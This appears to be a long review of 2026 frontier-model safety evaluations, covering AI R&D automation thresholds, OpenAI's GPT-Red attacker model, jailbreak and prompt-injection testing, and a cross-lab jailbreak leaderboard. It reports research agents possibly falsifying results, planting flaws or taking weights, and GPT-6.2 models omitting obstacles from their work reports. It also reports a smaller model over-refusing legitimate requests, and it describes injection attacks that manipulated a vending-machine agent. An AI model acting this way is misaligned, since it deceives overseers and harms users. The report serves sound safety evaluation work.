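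The two testers may be measuring different things. A model can be at the frontier without being ahead of its predecessor if its predecessor was also at the frontier. The clearest difference on Zero Energy is in efficiency. A typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. That difference would matter to an attacker, who could make about five attempts for the former price of two, but it would not show up in a count of solved challenges.

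OpenAI again rated the model Critical, the highest level in its framework. Mowshowitz suggests that there should perhaps be a higher one. Until there is, further progress in cyber attack cannot change a model's classification, and OpenAI's remaining decisions are about access. It tightened access for GPT-6.2 Astra, planning to offer the version that refuses fewer cyber requests only to a smaller, separately approved group.

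## AI research tests from Claude Opus 4.6 to GPT-6.2 Astra

The biology and cyber thresholds are mostly about what outsiders might do with a model, while the main concern in AI research is how the laboratory that made the model uses it. A model that does much of the work of building its successor could speed up progress until dangerous abilities emerge faster than anyone can test for them. If each new model let a laboratory build the next one in four-fifths of the time the last one took, and the first gap between models were twelve months, the fourth would be only about six. That is roughly how long Hong and colleagues took to publish their biology trial after its last session.

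OpenAI and Anthropic define the worrying level of ability in different ways.

| Threshold | In plain words |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model fully automates AI research, either as a superhuman research scientist or by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
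| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 (used for Claude Opus 4.6) | The model can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic who works remotely |
| Anthropic, acceleration test (used for Claude Opus 5.5) | AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress |

OpenAI's High level and AI R&D-4 are defined by a job a model could do, while the acceleration test and part of OpenAI's Critical level are defined by how fast AI research progresses. The speed of research is more closely tied to the danger, but a laboratory can measure an acceleration only after its research has sped up.

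### Claude Opus 4.6 and the survey of 16 staff

Anthropic began with automated tests. In late 2025, it had Claude Opus 4.5 train a language model, forecast a time series, teach a simulated four-legged robot by trial and error, and write a new compiler, among other tasks. Passing these rule-out tests did not show that a model could replace a researcher, because research also involves deciding what to try next and working for weeks on a vague problem.

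Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, saturated most of these tests. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique on the forum GreaterWrong, cites a task in which the model made a program run 427 times faster using an experimental scaffold (supporting software around the model). The threshold for the task was a speed-up of 100 times, and Anthropic associated a speed-up of 300 times with about 40 hours of expert work. Going from 300 to 427 saves less than 0.1% of the original running time, so the ratios exaggerate the gain, although the last savings often take the most skill. Anthropic could clearly no longer cite this task as evidence that the model was weak.

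Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of its own staff, more than it had for Opus 4.5, whose card also included one. It asked 16 people whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding. None believed it could.

The staff also estimated how much the model raised their productivity. Their answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%, according to the system card as quoted in *The Memo* (lifearchitect, 2026). A gain of 100% means doing twice as much in the same time. If all 16 people gave an estimate, leaving out the highest would lower the mean to about 115%, so the median is the better summary.

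These answers are consistent. A model could double the output of everyone in a research group without being able to replace any of them. This is a weakness of AI R&D-4 itself, because research could accelerate a great deal while every employee truthfully answered that the model could not do a junior colleague's job.

Anthropic relied on the survey because the saturated tests no longer provided useful evidence for ruling out the threshold. It acknowledged being in a "gray zone" where it could not simply rule the ability out. There is a reasonable case for asking staff, who use the model for the work the threshold describes, often for weeks at a time. An automated test of the same length would be expensive and hard to score.

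But 16 people is a small sample. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random and about one employee in six disagreed, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of the 16 did (0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05). A more serious problem, which a larger sample would not fix, is that the respondents worked for the company that wanted to release the model, and many presumably had a financial stake in that company. They also had to predict what three months of better tools would achieve.

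Productivity estimates have been badly wrong before. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them down by 19%. Models have improved a lot since then, so the trial is weak evidence about the effect of Opus 4.6, but it shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether a tool helps.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, shows how much depended on the survey. Anthropic argued that because Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers, there was very little risk of the model automating any kind of research and development. That is a fair inference if models are better at AI research than at other sciences, which seems likely because so much of the work is programming, but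 AI researchers are not well placed to judge it. METR also drew on other evidence, including early results from a test called MirrorCode and its own estimates of how long a software task Claude models can handle.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, on thezvi, Mowshowitz responded "Yikes" to the use of the survey. He thought Anthropic was right to release the model and that other companies' systems were worse. But in the second part of the review, also on thezvi, he wrote that the process was breaking down and was not on track to reliably get the right answer for Claude Opus 5.

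Anthropic chose to publish a Sabotage Risk Report, arguing that the model was unlikely to cause serious harm by acting against its developers' intentions. Its policy required such an argument for models at AI R&D-4, so even if the staff were wrong about the threshold, Anthropic would have met part of the requirements for crossing it. The report came out on 10 February, a few days after the model.

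### Measuring progress with a capability index

In its May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model, so it did not need a fresh judgement. This saves work, but it makes the assessment of the most capable model more important, because the conclusions about weaker models depend on it.

For its strongest models, Anthropic now looks at the trend in a combined capability index. It uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI built to put models and benchmarks on one scale. In the Epoch version, a model with ability *C* taking a benchmark of difficulty *D* should get a score of about

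1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))),

where *α* describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Suppose *α* is 0.1 and *D* is 150. A model with an ability of 150 scores 50%, and one with 160 scores 73%. Further up, a model with 180 scores 95% and one with 190 scores 98%. The same ten points of ability are worth 23 percentage points in the middle of the benchmark and only three near the top. An index can therefore keep tracking progress after individual benchmarks saturate, as long as someone keeps adding harder ones.

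An index can show that models are improving faster, but not why. A laboratory might have bought more chips, hired more people or focused on skills that raise benchmark scores. Mowshowitz writes on thezvi that Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on Epoch's index and that the two are now about level. He thinks there is some chance that the faster trend partly reflects Anthropic catching up and shifting its focus.

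The index also leaves out abilities that benchmarks do not test. For example, a model could get much better at choosing promising experiments, which would matter a great deal for research, and gain very little on the index. Ten points at the top of the scale may also take more or less research than ten points lower down. If they take less, the index will rise faster even when researchers are making discoveries at the same rate.

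### Has AI doubled the pace of progress?

Anthropic's acceleration test is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. In September 2026, Anthropic did not find such an effect for Claude Opus 5.5.

About six weeks later, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation into Anthropic's internal research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

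This is remarkably close to the threshold, though it does not show that Anthropic crossed it. Let *r* be the new pace divided by the old one, and *f* the share of the extra progress that AI caused. Without the other causes, the pace would have been

1 + *f*(*r* − 1)

times the old one. With *r* at 1.9, the result is below 2 even if AI caused all of the extra progress. If AI caused 60%, it is about 1.5. At the top of METR's interval, where *r* is 2.8, AI would only have to account for 56% of the extra progress to reach a doubling. METR's estimate is therefore compatible with Anthropic being well below the threshold or somewhat above it.

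The baseline also matters. AI tools were already helping Anthropic's researchers before October 2025, so a comparison with that period leaves out part of AI's total effect. Anthropic's conclusion and METR's finding can both be right, particularly since METR thought AI's contribution was growing and Anthropic had made its judgement earlier. But very little margin remains, and a reader who saw only the September conclusion might have assumed there was plenty.

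METR also collected staff productivity estimates through informal Slack polls and interviews. People using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. In the February survey on Opus 4.6, the mean was about 2.5 times.

It is hard to reconcile a twelvefold gain with a pace that has not quite doubled. One explanation is that AI speeds up only part of the work. If it makes a share *p* of the work *k* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

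1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*).

For *k* = 12 and an overall speed-up of 1.9, *p* is about 52%. The other half might be waiting for training runs, or decisions that people still make themselves. If so, even an infinitely fast assistant could raise the overall speed-up only to about 2.1, unless it also took over some of that remaining work.

However, METR did not see evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, which is hard to reconcile with half the work still going at its old speed. The staff may be overestimating, or they may be counting work they would not have thought worth doing before. The comparison is also slightly unfair, because the twelvefold figure is for the newest model and the 1.9 covers a whole year. If most of the effect is recent, the current pace may be higher than the yearly average.

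METR's investigation is a better check than an internal survey because an outside organisation drew the conclusions. But METR still used Anthropic's index and the opinions of Anthropic's staff, so an error in either could affect its findings.

### The share of research that Claude "leads"

In September 2026, Anthropic published a more direct measure, the R&D Automation Index. It estimates what share of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

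The index would not measure the kind of help that has mattered most so far. METR found that people still controlled the research at Anthropic and that much of the acceleration came from people using models as assistants. A researcher who works several times faster with Claude still leads the project, so the speedup would not raise the share that Claude leads. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role, and the index is better suited to measuring those.

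A rising share also does not show how much human work Claude has taken over. Suppose a company runs 100 projects of equal size, all led by people, and then adds 35 more that would not have been worth an employee's time. If Claude leads those 35, its share is 26%, but people still lead 100 projects. Whether the extra projects speed up progress depends on how useful they are, which the share does not measure.

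Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. This makes it practical to rate a large amount of work, but a model might systematically give too much or too little credit to another version of itself. It also creates a more awkward safety problem, because the index is meant as a warning that people are handing over too much of the research to AI systems, and it relies on the judgement of those same systems. Having people rate a random sample of the same work without seeing the model's ratings would help to detect both problems.

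### GPT-6.2 Astra reaches High

OpenAI continued to rely on tests of particular research skills. Its card for GPT-5.2 listed four: reproducing code changes made by OpenAI engineers, entering machine-learning competitions, replicating published papers, and answering questions about problems that had delayed OpenAI projects. According to OpenAI, neither the GPT-5.6 models nor GPT-6 Astra reached the High threshold in AI self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, was the first publicly available model to reach it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Sol stayed below the threshold.

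The GPT-6.2 card divides five tests into an Initial Stage and a Secondary Stage.

| Test | Stage | What the model does | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Initial | Finds out why an OpenAI experiment failed, using its code and logs | Noticing that an apparently successful experiment is wrong |
| KernelGen 1P | Initial | Writes a kernel, a small program for one calculation, that beats a reference version on an OpenAI chip and gives the same output | Deciding which calculations are worth speeding up |
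| NanoGPT | Secondary | Reduces the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy | Whether the improvement works for a large model |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Secondary | Improves a trained model on a given task, with limited time and computing power | Choosing the task |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Secondary | Trains a model on competition data, for ranking against reference solutions | Research questions that have no score |

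The Initial Stage tests cover single pieces of engineering work, which presumably take fewer resources to test. In the Secondary Stage, the model has to train or improve another model, so it must plan and run experiments and learn from the results. That is closer to what the threshold describes, though all five tests give the model a clear goal. Providing the goal is less of a problem for High than it would be for Critical, because a research engineer working as an assistant usually gets tasks from someone else, while a superhuman research scientist would have to choose them.

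The most striking result was on NanoGPT, where Zvi Mowshowitz reports "a huge jump". He takes it as a sign of how quickly AI can go from being not very helpful on a task to being very helpful. A moderate gain in reliability could produce such a change when a task has several steps. If an improvement requires five steps in a row to succeed, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time will complete all five in about 8% of attempts. At 90% per step, it will complete them in about 59%.

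The jump may partly reflect the model's familiarity with published solutions. Since 2024, programmers have competed publicly to train a small model of this kind as fast as possible, and many of the winning tricks are online. Reusing a known trick is still useful engineering, but it is weaker evidence that the model can discover new ones. The debugging test is less exposed to this problem because it uses OpenAI's own failed experiments.

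Mowshowitz thinks the five tests do not give a great picture of the model's ability on their own but are good enough when combined with a general impression from internal use. He also wanted OpenAI to show more curiosity about why some scores had fallen. Such an impression is a form of staff judgement, which Anthropic turned to because its tests had saturated. OpenAI may need staff judgement even with tests that still distinguish between models, because its threshold concerns the help researchers get from the model, and none of the five tests includes a researcher.

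### What OpenAI did about the rating

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the main safeguard required at the High level of self-improvement is security against theft. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the company also considered what the model itself might do while carrying out research. It could alter test code or results, create unsuitable training data, put vulnerabilities into research software, or give researchers misleading accounts of experiments. Each of these could look like ordinary work and do no immediate harm, but if nobody noticed, the errors could undermine the training and safety measures of later models. A research agent could also obtain passwords or model weights and go beyond what anyone authorised.

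Before using the model more widely in Codex, its programming tool, OpenAI evaluated the model's behaviour and better isolated its research environments. It also built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them, Infobae reports. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for admitting that the model had reached High and says that the measures "are not nothing", but he does not expect them to be enough when it matters most.

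The same card reports some evidence of misleading accounts. Both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when describing their work. Such omissions can cause trouble even if they aren't deliberate. If a model doesn't mention that half of an experiment failed to run, a researcher may trust a result that means very little.

### Why the two laboratories' judgements are hard to compare

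OpenAI gives every model the same tasks, so its tests can show that GPT-6.2 Astra is better at training small models than its predecessors. The tests can also provide a warning before the model has changed anything at the company. But a good score does not show that research is moving faster. Anthropic's newer measures track the pace and organisation of research directly, so they can detect effects that no test designer thought of. Those effects are hard to attribute to any one model, because researchers use several, and the measures need months of data to produce a clear result.

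The same evidence could therefore lead to different ratings. In February 2026, the typical respondent at Anthropic thought Opus 4.6 had doubled their output. Doubling a researcher's output is like giving them an equally productive assistant, which closely resembles OpenAI's High threshold. If the estimates were accurate, Opus 4.6 might have qualified as High under OpenAI's definition nine months before GPT-6.2 Astra did. Anthropic's threshold required the model to replace a person, so doubling a researcher's output did not meet it.

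OpenAI's separation of Astra from Sol raises a similar question. OpenAI also tracks a capability index based on Epoch's, and thezvi describes the gap between the two models on it as very small. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says Sol comes within half a point of Astra on the programming benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, at about a fifth of the cost. Many OpenAI employees use Sol as their default model for technical and other work.

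On some research tasks, five attempts by Sol might be more useful than one by Astra. The threshold concerns the total help researchers get, so a cheap model that everyone uses all day could matter as much as a somewhat stronger one. OpenAI can point to other tests on which the two models differed substantially, and any threshold will separate some models with similar abilities. Still, Sol's rating is less certain than Astra's, because the reliability of a low score depends on how well the testers elicited the model's abilities.

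Neither method fits easily with a report published at a model's release, because the risk from AI research begins with internal use. OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first model at High that it has deployed externally, which leaves open whether an unreleased model reached High earlier. METR connected the recent productivity gains at Anthropic with three internal models that finished training between July and October 2026, none of which was publicly available when METR published its findings.

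## Human and automated red-teaming in OpenAI's cards of 2026

Most of the tests described so far start from a question written in advance, such as whether a model can find the error in a laboratory protocol. In red-teaming, people or other models try to make a model show dangerous ability or harmful behaviour, and they change their approach according to what they find.

Laboratories red-team models for two purposes. The first is to discover dangerous abilities that no existing test covers. Two pandemic experts did this when they looked for dangerous new ideas in GPT-6.2 Astra. Red-teamers usually use a helpful-only model for this purpose, and a discovery may lead the laboratory to write a new test or reconsider a rating. The second purpose is to find out whether safeguards hold, so red-teamers attack a version with its refusals, and often its monitors, switched on. The laboratory already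 assumes that the model has the dangerous ability, and a successful attack shows what needs repair.

A jailbreak is an attack by the user, whereas an indirect prompt injection comes from a third party, and the user is usually the victim. For example, when someone asks an assistant to deal with their email, a stranger's message may contain instructions meant for the assistant. OpenAI also tests "direct" prompt injections, in which a user tries to override the rules that OpenAI or a software developer has set for the model.

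### From crowdworkers to attacker models

Two papers from 2022 established the manual and automated approaches to red-teaming. Ganguli, Lovitt, Kernion and colleagues (2022), at Anthropic, described the manual approach in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They paid crowdworkers to talk to models of several sizes and try to get harmful responses, and they published 38,961 of these attacks. Among models trained with human feedback, larger ones were harder to attack, but size made little difference for the other types.

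In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang, Song and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind used a language model to attack a chatbot. The model wrote questions for the chatbot, and a classifier picked out tens of thousands of offensive replies. Crowdworkers could not have produced test questions so cheaply, but the method could find only the kinds of harm that the classifier recognised.

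For GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI relied mainly on human testers, the fifty or more outside specialists mentioned in the model's system card. Their expertise mattered because a chemist can recognise a dangerous answer that looks harmless to a crowdworker, and can tell when an answer only sounds dangerous.

OpenAI published a paper on each approach in November 2024. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) discusses how to choose outside experts, what access to give them and how to turn their findings into repeatable tests. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) addresses a weakness of attacker models, which tend to repeat one trick that works when they are rewarded for each success. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues had a model generate many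 different goals, then trained the attacker to reach them in ways that differed from its earlier attempts.

### Combining people and attacker models

In a hypothetical example of how human and automated red-teaming work together, a company wants to use an AI assistant that reads suppliers' invoices and prepares payments. A fraud specialist decides that the red team should worry most about a payment to an account the company never approved. She also specifies what an attacker can control (the text of one invoice, but none of the company's own instructions) and what counts as success. Without these limits, an attacker model might succeed in ways that no real criminal could.

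Human testers then attack the assistant by hand and find that it trusts one type of document far too readily. This is a new kind of failure, but they have only a few examples of it, so an attacker model writes 10,000 variants. A grader, which may be another model or a program that checks whether a payment went out, flags 400 of the variants as successful attacks.

Graders make mistakes, so people check 100 of the 400 flagged cases and confirm that 70 are successful attacks. The true number among the 400 is therefore probably about 280. People also read a sample of the 9,600 cases that the grader passed, because a grader that overlooks successful attacks makes the assistant look safer than it is.

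The team runs some of the confirmed attacks as regression tests on every later version to check that old weaknesses have not returned, and uses others as training data. After training, the assistant resists nearly all attacks from the same attacker model, but it may only have learned to recognise that model's patterns. The team therefore also tests it against an attacker that was not used in training. If the assistant resists that attacker too, the improvement probably generalizes, at least to similar attacks.

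OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns that grading errors matter more in its jailbreak test, where the model has to withstand many attacks in a row. If the grader wrongly marks one harmless response in a thousand as harmful, a model that never gives a harmful response would still appear to fail at least once in 100 attempts with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI's main attacker model is GPT-Red, which it used in training GPT-5.6 and described in July 2026. OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, alongside a varied group of defender models (OpenAI, *GPT-Red*, 2026). GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a genuine failure, and the defenders earn one when they resist and also finish the user's original task. The defenders must finish the task because they could otherwise earn rewards by ignoring everything they read, which would make them useless. As the defenders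 improve, GPT-Red must find stronger and more varied attacks to keep earning rewards.

OpenAI says that training GPT-Red, a model built to attack other models, took as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs. Post-training turns a raw language model into a product. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red inside the company because it would be useful to real attackers.

To compare GPT-Red with human red-teamers, OpenAI recreated a 2025 prompt-injection challenge with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. None of the scenarios had been used in GPT-Red's training.

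OpenAI does not say how much time or how many attempts each side had, and a difference in attempts alone can produce a large gap. If each attempt at a scenario had a 1% chance of success, 14 attempts per scenario would break about 13% of the scenarios and 182 would break about 84%. OpenAI also fixed the scenarios and goals in advance, so the comparison measured skill at reaching a given goal. It did not test whether GPT-Red could work out which failures deserve attention, which is much of what human experts contribute.

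GPT-Red did well outside such challenges too. OpenAI's office had a vending machine run by an AI agent, and GPT-Red practised on a simulation of it before attacking the real one. It got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and to cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses to the agent's maker, Andon Labs.

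An early version of GPT-Red also found a new class of attack, which worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. So attacker models can find new kinds of failure as well as produce variants of old ones, although people still had to decide what would count as a failure.

Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had been trained against GPT-Red, so this figure partly measures how well it learned to resist that particular attacker, although OpenAI tested it on scenarios kept out of the training. The GPT-5.6 card reports that Sol did about as well as its recent predecessors on jailbreaks that adapt over several turns. OpenAI was still changing that test and called the results directional, but they suggest that training against prompt injection did little to protect the model against jailbreaks.

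### Universal jailbreaks and the bounty

OpenAI gives priority to universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. It reasons that a serious cyber operation takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. If an attacker needs 50 exchanges and has to craft a new jailbreak for each, with a 95% chance of success every time, all 50 will succeed only about 8% of the time. A universal jailbreak avoids this problem because the attacker can reuse it.

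Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours searching for such jailbreaks automatically, which is about 80 years of work for a single chip. It measured the best one it found by how many tasks the model solved on CyberGym, a benchmark of software flaws:

| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Ordinary use of GPT-5.6 Sol, no jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, with blocking switched off | 83.0% |
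| Jailbreak, against the safeguards at the start of testing | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, after OpenAI's repairs | 0% |

Some jailbreaks impair a model so badly that its help is of little use. The 83.0% result shows that this one barely reduced the model's ability, so the protection came almost entirely from the blocking. The final 0% is reassuring about this jailbreak, which OpenAI had studied closely, but it is weak evidence about jailbreaks that nobody had found yet.

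Outside testers found more. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the card appeared, often within hours. OpenAI reports that these jailbreaks allowed long tasks such as developing exploits and did not seem to reduce the model's abilities. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one, but AISI expected further testing to find similar attacks. This is the most worrying safeguard result in the GPT-5.6 card, because a skilled team kept finding new attacks even though the repairs worked on known ones.

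Unlike a criminal, AISI could read the monitoring model's reasoning, see the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and learn immediately which parts of an attempt had triggered an alert. An ordinary attacker may therefore need much longer than the hours AISI took. OpenAI gives testers this access so that they can find more weaknesses in a limited amount of testing time.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, describes targeted red-teaming for cyber and biology and feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. OpenAI also launched a bounty for universal jailbreaks with the model. A bounty puts testers in a position closer to a real attacker's. It can attract people the company would never have thought to hire, and it pays them only for results. But if nobody claims the reward, outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguards were strong or few skilled people tried. Someone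 who finds a working jailbreak may also gain more by not reporting it.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company tested GPT-6 Astra on jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran new rounds of automated attacks. None of the previously reported cyber jailbreaks produced a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench, a benchmark of known browser flaws.

Four experienced private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, which are that it unlocks forbidden help and leaves the model capable. However, OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits, and the company added protections against them. Its staff could read the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which may be why they found jailbreaks that the four organisations had not.

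OpenAI reports 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of the automated search on Astra. The figure excludes the computing power that the attackers used, and OpenAI says its newer attackers are more efficient, so the figure does not show that OpenAI searched less on Astra than on GPT-5.6.

### How GPT-6 Astra resisted jailbreaks

The Astra card reports two kinds of jailbreak test on the model alone, without the monitors that protect the public product. One uses a fixed set of prompts that attacker models wrote, half of them from a held-out attacker. The table shows how often each model refused to give unsafe help.

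| Subject of the request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's lowest possible rate on the held-out half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 94.6% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 96.4% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.4% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| Cyber attack | 59.0% | 91.5% | 83.0% |

The last column is a worst-case estimate, not a figure published by OpenAI. The published rates combine both halves, so they don't show whether Astra did well only against the attackers it had trained with. If all of its failures fell in the held-out half, the failure rate there would be twice the overall rate. For cyber attack, that would be 17% instead of 8.5%, which means a refusal rate of 83%. Even then, Astra would have done much better in every category than Sol did overall. The improvement clearly extends beyond the attackers used in training,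 though the held-out attacker may have resembled them.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Sol because OpenAI's attacker models wrote these prompts specifically to get past earlier GPT models, so the older models were bound to do badly. Sol's refusal rate of 5.8% does not mean that 94.2% of jailbreak attempts on it would succeed in practice. OpenAI also cited the two cyber figures, 91.5% and 59%, in *Path to Astra* as evidence of better safeguards. These figures show that Astra resists attacks that defeated its predecessors, but they don't measure how it would do against prompts written to defeat Astra. The next card's fixed set will probably contain some of those prompts.

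The other test uses attackers that adapt their strategy to the model's answers over several turns. OpenAI describes them as quite different from the attackers used in training and says that Astra improved on earlier models. It scores this test by the worst case, so if an attacker has *n* attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This is a sensible standard where one success could do serious harm, and it is stricter than an average refusal rate. A model that refuses 99% of attempts still fails about 63% of the time if the attacker has 100 independent attempts.

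GPT-6 Luna, the smallest model in the family, refused 87.5% of the cyber jailbreaks, while the more capable GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8%. OpenAI acknowledges that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

### Prompt injection and repeated attempts

OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to indirect prompt injection with automated attacks based on GPT-Red. Astra resisted 99.79% of the attacks, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the failure rate fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Astra also resisted 99.99% of attempts to override higher-priority instructions, and OpenAI considers that test saturated.

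Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI systems against attacks, tested the models with 1,810 attacks selected from public competitions earlier in 2026. The attacks covered coding, control of a computer and the use of other software tools. An attack succeeded if it got the model to do something harmful, such as leak data or make an unauthorised payment. With up to 15 attempts at each scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against Sol.

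These rates sound much worse than 0.21%, mainly because they count a scenario as broken if any of 15 attempts works. If each attempt had the same chance *p* of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

and the chance for a single attempt would be

*p* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*).

With *n* = 15, Astra's 8.5% corresponds to about 0.6% per attempt, and Sol's 27.0% to about 2.1%. By the same formula, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 117 attempts against Astra and 33 against Sol.

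Astra was roughly three and a half times harder to attack in Gray Swan's test and eighteen times harder in OpenAI's test with its automated attacker, GPT-Red. The tests use different scenarios, so the two ratios are not strictly comparable. But the difference is what one would expect if training against GPT-Red helped most with attacks resembling GPT-Red's, so Gray Swan's result is probably the better guide to how well outside attackers will do. Even that result may overstate Astra's resistance, because the competitors did not design these attacks for Astra.

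Real attempts are not independent, so the per-attempt figures are only illustrations. Some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If the attacks always worked in 8.5% of the scenarios and never in the rest, the success rate would be 8.5% on the first attempt, and another 14 attempts would add nothing. Astra's average rate per attempt could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5%, depending on how much the scenarios differ.

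An attacker who sees why one attempt failed can improve the next, so the chance of success may rise with repeated attempts. OpenAI suspends accounts that repeatedly probe for dangerous help with biology or cyber attacks, which cuts off further attempts from them. Suspending accounts is less useful against prompt injection, because the attacker can plant hostile text on a web page and wait for many users' assistants to read it.

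Anthropic's reporting makes the effect of repeated attempts easier to see. Its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 gave results on a Gray Swan benchmark of strong prompt injections. With extended reasoning, the attack success rate was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after 10 and 63.0% after 100. If attempts were independent, a 4.7% success rate per attempt would produce rates of 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. The reported rate was close to this after 10 attempts but far lower after 100, presumably because some scenarios were very hard to break however often the attackers tried.

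Anthropic also reported coding and computer use separately, which helps customers who need only one of them. OpenAI's headline figure of 99.79% is an average for single attacks, so it doesn't show what happens when an attacker keeps trying. The Gray Swan results in the Astra card do cover 1, 10 and 15 attempts, so OpenAI has partly adopted the more informative format of reporting repeated attempts. The two companies' results cannot be used to rank their models because the benchmarks contain different attacks.

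### The same attacks on four models

FAR.AI, a research non-profit, tried to provide such a ranking in July 2026. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) argues that laboratories usually compare a model's safeguards with those of its predecessor, which shows whether they have improved but not whether they are good enough. FAR.AI ran the same attacks under the same conditions on four leading models.

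FAR.AI split known jailbreaks into components and built software that recombined them. It then sent several hundred thousand prompts on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. It called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one of these areas, and it estimated how much an attacker using the same software would have to spend to find one.

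| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all areas tested; $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably more than $14,000 |

The gap between Grok 4.5 and the two strongest models is at least 240-fold. Some successful attacks used components from public forums. This suggests that the weaker results were due more to how much the companies had invested than to any unsolved scientific problem. FAR.AI says defences already exist for every weakness it found.

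FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same month that OpenAI published AISI's finding of one in every round. FAR.AI's figures are for a low-effort attacker who recombines known techniques, while AISI had specialists with inside information who looked for new ones. AISI also tested safeguards that OpenAI was still repairing. Both results can be correct, and together they suggest that Sol was well protected against amateurs but not against a determined expert team. FAR.AI similarly notes that, for some models, an attacker with real expertise could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

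FAR.AI also deliberately held back some attacks, and its dollar figures estimate the cost of searching for a jailbreak, not the price one would sell for. It argues more broadly that attackers will move to whichever capable model is easiest to break, so the safety of all of them depends on the least secure. This is convincing where models have similar abilities, but less so for the most advanced cyber work, because a criminal who breaks a less capable model does not gain Astra's abilities.

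### Harmful text and actual harm

FAR.AI counted how many harmful requests a model answered, as red-teamers have done since 2022. A long-standing objection is that this count covers only the text a model produces, so it can show that the model broke its rules without showing much about whether anyone is in more danger. A grader may mark an answer as dangerous because it confidently covers a forbidden subject, though the answer may be wrong, too vague to use, or available in any university library.

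OpenAI has a fairly good way to test whether a jailbroken model gives useful help with cyber attacks. It uses harmful text only as a first filter, then checks whether the model can solve tasks on CyberGym or ExploitBench. A working exploit is easy to distinguish from a confident but useless answer. These tests also showed that OpenAI's best jailbreak left the ability of GPT-5.6 Sol almost unchanged.

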